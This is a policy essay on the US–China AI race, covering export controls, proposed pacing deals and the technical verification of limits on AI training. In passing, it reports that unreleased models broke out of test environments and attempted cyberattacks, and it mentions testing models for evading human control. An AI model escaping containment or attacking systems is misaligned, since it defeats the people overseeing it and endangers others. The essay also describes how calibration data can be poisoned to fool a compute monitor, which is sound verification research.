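Chinese models are close behind American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap between open and closed models at about four months. Neither estimate covers unreleased models. The gap could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months as the United States restricts chips and cracks down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

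The gap in compute, the chips and processing time that AI needs, is much larger. At the start of 2026 American companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. China does have more electricity to spare, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*,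 think its new power plants could help it narrow the gap.

American policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimated that this remote access was equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

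In November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centers. It also requires licenses for five countries from which chips were likely to reach China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than China under two policies:

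| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably muddle along between the two, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation.

The two countries look nearly equal when judged by the three-month gap between their models, but not by the six- or sevenfold gap in compute. Which gap matters more depends on whether AI can take over AI research. If it can, a country with several times the compute could run several times as many artificial researchers, and the gap in models might suddenly grow. Rhodium Group describes this as the central disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short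 time to use its advantage, while their opponents expect self-improving AI to be another step in ordinary progress.

### Whether China would accept second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower development, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein want the US to be ready to threaten "throttling," or holding back China's progress, and to drop that threat in exchange for an agreement in which both countries pace themselves. If China refused, throttling would force it to race from further behind.

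Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would double the compute gap in 2027, so the threat seems to have some force. By 2030, however, a successful Chinese chip industry could have undone most of the effect. Throttling could also backfire. China Books Review points out that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American projects. The threat also works only if Beijing believes that Washington would relax the restrictions in return. The November rule took effect without a pacing deal, and an administration that eased it now would be accused of making a concession to China in exchange for a promise.

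Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, opposes bargaining over safety. He writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel," in which each country makes its own models safer because it thinks its own security requires it. The two countries would compare how they test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would want even an adversary to have it. The United States could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models.

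Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered more safety in exchange for chips, because people who work on safety only as a concession will do it badly. This argument is good for research but weaker for pacing, because training fewer models causes the same delay even if a government does it reluctantly. Salib's bargain and Sheehan's exchanges could therefore go on at the same time. The exchanges alone would make sense if both governments already feared an accident more than they wanted to win. They might also strengthen that fear, but they give a government determined to win no new reason to slow down.

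China Books Review takes the Soviet precedent more literally and expects no credible talks on controlling AI until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Until then it recommends "restrained advantage." When an American model passed an agreed threshold, the United States would give others time to strengthen their defenses, and China would promise to do the same if it ever got ahead. Mythos could be used to test selected Chinese companies' software, with Anthropic's engineers in charge and a cap on use. This would make each new model less frightening to the other side. But if self-improving AI makes a lead permanent, China may never catch up, in which case the talks would never happen.

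Moscow's rejection of the 1964 missile freeze supports the idea that a country will not sign an agreement that stops it from catching up. Chinese officials may also interpret the rest of the Cold War differently from Americans. The Townhall piece recounts a meeting in Beijing where its author brought up US–Soviet nuclear coordination and a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

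If the deal slowed both countries equally, the United States would keep its lead. If it set a ceiling that no model could exceed, China could catch up, perhaps in only about three months by Raschka's estimate of the gap, so China should prefer a ceiling. The United States should prefer an equal slowdown, and would have reason to accept a ceiling only if it feared the models above that ceiling more than it wanted to build them first.

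## Whether limits on AI could be verified

A ceiling on models and an equal slowdown would both require Washington and Beijing to know roughly how much AI training the other was doing. Daley examines a more modest agreement that raises the same problem. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. Each could still train whatever it liked without taking the other by surprise. Companies would keep records of their chip use in a form that reveals tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

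Daley assumes that both governments want the warning and asks whether they could verify the agreement. Monitors would have to know where the chips are and what they are used for. From outside a country, monitors can find most large data centers and roughly estimate how many chips the country has, but they can learn very little about what the chips are used for.

### Finding the data centers

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. *Huawei Horinger*, a page by the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit). The estimates relied on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company statements. Moving fans left colored streaks in a satellite image, which Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*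 gives as one clue that a building was operating in August. None of this required China's permission, and it exposed little that a foreign intelligence agency could not already find out.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100 chips. In the test behind this estimate, a computer program recognized every site above that size and missed all four below it. A 10-megawatt site has unusually large cooling towers for its building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A government could also disguise a larger site. Electricity records might help, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power as steadily as data centers do,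 and monitors would need the local utility's cooperation.

How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computation is allowed for training. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap training at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach these limits if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100.

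| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

A computing cluster just small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need eight years to exceed a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, but only three days to exceed a limit of 10²⁴. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt led by the United States and China, uses the lower limit.

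A high computing threshold is easier to check, but it will not stay adequate for long. As developers improve their algorithms, they need less computation to produce an equally capable model, so the threshold has to fall to cover smaller sites. A ban on research into better algorithms would be even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, although researchers often need many more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale.

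### Counting the chips

*Summary* (2026), a verification guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends tracking chips instead of data centers because so few companies can make the chips. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at the factories could register each new chip and follow it to a data center. They would also learn how many chips each company made and who bought them.

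Registering new chips would not account for those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which analysts can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough in principle for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each.

China's own factories are a harder problem, since inspectors could count chips there only with Beijing's consent. Outsiders can at least put rough bounds on the factories' output. Analysts at Epoch AI calculate that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But an estimate of China's total stock does not show who has the chips or what they do with them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for something like a rule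 requiring sellers to identify their customers.

An honest Chinese inventory would also show which companies had evaded American export controls. Beijing would be giving Washington a list of buyers to cut off, so it has a reason to refuse to provide one even if it intends to obey the agreement.

### Learning what the chips are doing

A data center training a new model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions, and most AI chips can do either. Existing regulation does not solve this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the European Union, and finds that all rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

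Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods that could provide such a check:

| Method | What monitors would learn | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | What each chip has run | Both sides have to trust the chip's makers | Basic versions exist, but not ones fit for use between rivals |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | The taps have access to companies' most valuable secrets | Designs |
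| Power sensors, with repeats of sample calculations | Whether declared work accounts for all the computation | Small violations fit inside the margin of error | Early laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know and will risk telling | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts agree | People can lie | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Coverage is uncertain, and others cannot easily check the evidence | In use |

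Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect a determined state to get around the technical methods until engineers have made substantial progress.

The most detailed recent test of a power sensor is encouraging, but it involved only one chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to an Nvidia H200's power supply and recorded more than 23 hours of current. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and raised an alarm at anything else. Although it was given no examples of training, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier programs had learned from such examples, and one of them detected only 43 percent of cases when the operator used a disguise that the examples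 didn't include.

Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so monitors would have to look for many chips behaving oddly together. An operator could also interfere with how the program learns. Monitors have to record samples of permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator could spoil the samples by training a model during the recording. In one trial, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration samples hid a run completely, without causing any alarms on permitted work. Undisguised training still set off the alarm, so the system would have seemed to work if monitors had tested it in the obvious way.

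Monitors could also check the data leaving a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects the data center to the outside world. Each device would compute a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through it. An auditor could later ask for the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check that data, so a company that trained a forbidden model would struggle to get it out unnoticed. Neither country would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

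Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology, and a large training project has many employees who might come forward. But the Soviet germ weapons program also had many employees, and it stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years. Fewer people would know about a hidden training run, and it could be over in weeks.

### Testing the models themselves

The amount of computation used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what it can do. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer when it answers. Governments worried about bioweapons or hacking would therefore want to test the models directly.

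Anyone can test a published model, and since most Chinese companies release their models' weights, Americans can examine Chinese models more closely than the Chinese can examine closed American ones. But Baker and colleagues note that such tests miss any model a company or an army keeps private. A dishonest developer might also recognize the tests and rig the answers. Testing an unreleased model requires access to it, and a rival would learn from the results how good the model was at, for example, breaking into computers.

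Each government would also need someone to test frontier models, but according to Asia Society, neither has an agency clearly in charge of evaluating them. An American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process focused on cyberattacks, but companies take part voluntarily.

Rules for AI in weapons would be harder still to check. A satellite image of a drone does not show whether a person approves its targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile devices such as weapons. Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

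### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

If the United States and China monitored Daley's agreement only from outside, it would be what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. The faster cheating succeeds and the more the cheater gains, the better the chance of detection such a deal needs. A company with 100,000 chips could finish an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, and from outside this would look like ordinary business. Its government could then use the model for hacking or research without revealing that it existed. Outside monitoring is therefore least able to detect the cheating that most needs to be detected, so the agreement would also need records from inside the data centers and visits to them.

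A 100,000-chip site in China can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If it reported its total computation annually and monitors could confirm the total to within 10 percent, the margin of error could conceal an entire run of 10²⁶ operations. If it reported monthly, hiding the same run within the margin would take almost ten months, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time to find it.

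Monthly reports also reveal more. American analysts could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a Chinese company was about to finish a new model, or how often its chips broke down. Better AI tools would help the analysts catch smaller violations, but would also help them extract more secrets from the same reports. Beijing would have to consider what future tools might find in the stored data, and might go back to yearly reports. American opponents of the agreement could then argue that China might hide a training run between reports, and demand inspectors, which would worry Beijing even more. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

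Daley has no AI negotiation to test this on, and the INF Treaty is a partial counterexample because the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory gave inspectors better evidence while revealing almost nothing else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which the article calls "filterability." Monitors would learn whether a company had complied and as little else as possible, and the monitored country could check what the monitors had collected and kept.

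A company can already use a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof to prove some things about a calculation without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation these proofs require as the main problem. Running the calculation in a protected area of a chip is much faster, but both governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

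### Missile silos and fermenters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains more generally why some technologies are harder to limit than others. Almost all technologies have both military and civilian uses, but they differ in how easily monitors can tell the two apart and in how deeply they are integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, monitors have to inspect the technology closely. Cooperation is hardest when the technology is also deeply integrated, because close inspection then exposes many things unrelated to the agreement.

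Daley uses their comparison of missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the factory around it may contain legitimate trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification, although disputes over export controls and biodefense also contributed.

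Daley places the chips that train frontier AI between these cases, but their position depends on what the agreement limits. A data center is like a silo in being large, immobile and fairly easy to recognize, while the work inside it is more like what happens in a fermenter. One cluster may serve chatbot customers, scientists and intelligence analysts on the same day, and a monitor who examined the work closely enough to identify a forbidden run would also learn about the rest. A limit on the number or size of data centers is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on what they do.

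### How long nuclear verification took to mature

Baker, who led the study of the six methods two years later, argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that with enough preparation, the problems of checking rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear powers had already managed. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data center. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, but they have faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody can count the violations that went undetected.

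Those systems all replaced weaker ones. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system in the 1990s, more than twenty years after the NPT entered into force. The superpowers took fifteen years to move from satellite monitoring to inspections. Daley adds that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later included in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

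Baker recommended starting with a weak system and improving it, as the history suggests. But the inspectors' worst failures involved undeclared sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centers to be the first thing to defeat an AI agreement. A system that began by inspecting only declared data centers would have the same weakness as early nuclear inspections. AI also develops too fast for monitors to spend twenty years learning from their mistakes.

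Baker named two preparations in particular: engineers would have to develop inspection methods that protected secrets, and governments would have to set up an incomplete system that they could strengthen quickly. Engineers have at least begun work on the first. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Researchers from China and Western countries have also begun to work together on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published joint proposals in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* five days after the Shenzhen summit, and wrote that practical arrangements still required research, testing and the involvement of governments and companies. The US and Chinese governments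 have not yet set up even an incomplete system.

### A limit that satellites could check

The 1963 test ban covered only what each side could detect from outside. The part of AI that is easiest to detect from outside is a large data center. Washington and Beijing could promise, for example, to declare every AI data center above 100 megawatts, or to build none above some much higher limit. Each could check the other's promise largely by satellite, without sending anyone inside. The 100-megawatt figure is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection reliable, which would leave some margin for concealment.

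Declaring data centers would give each government some warning of the other's plans, but it would not restrict either one. Limiting the size of data centers would have the same weakness as the test ban, but worse, because the United States and China could still train any model they liked in the data centers they already had or by linking several smaller sites. The limit would also interfere with ordinary business, since companies need large data centers to serve their customers.

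Daley's threshold for training runs would give each government more information about what it fears, but outsiders cannot reliably observe training runs, just as they could not reliably observe underground nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists learned to detect those tests within a few years, partly because rock kept carrying the waves in the same way. AI developers, however, keep changing how they train their models. Better sensors may help monitors find smaller violations, but a developer with a better algorithm can train an equally dangerous model in a building that the monitors would not think to watch.
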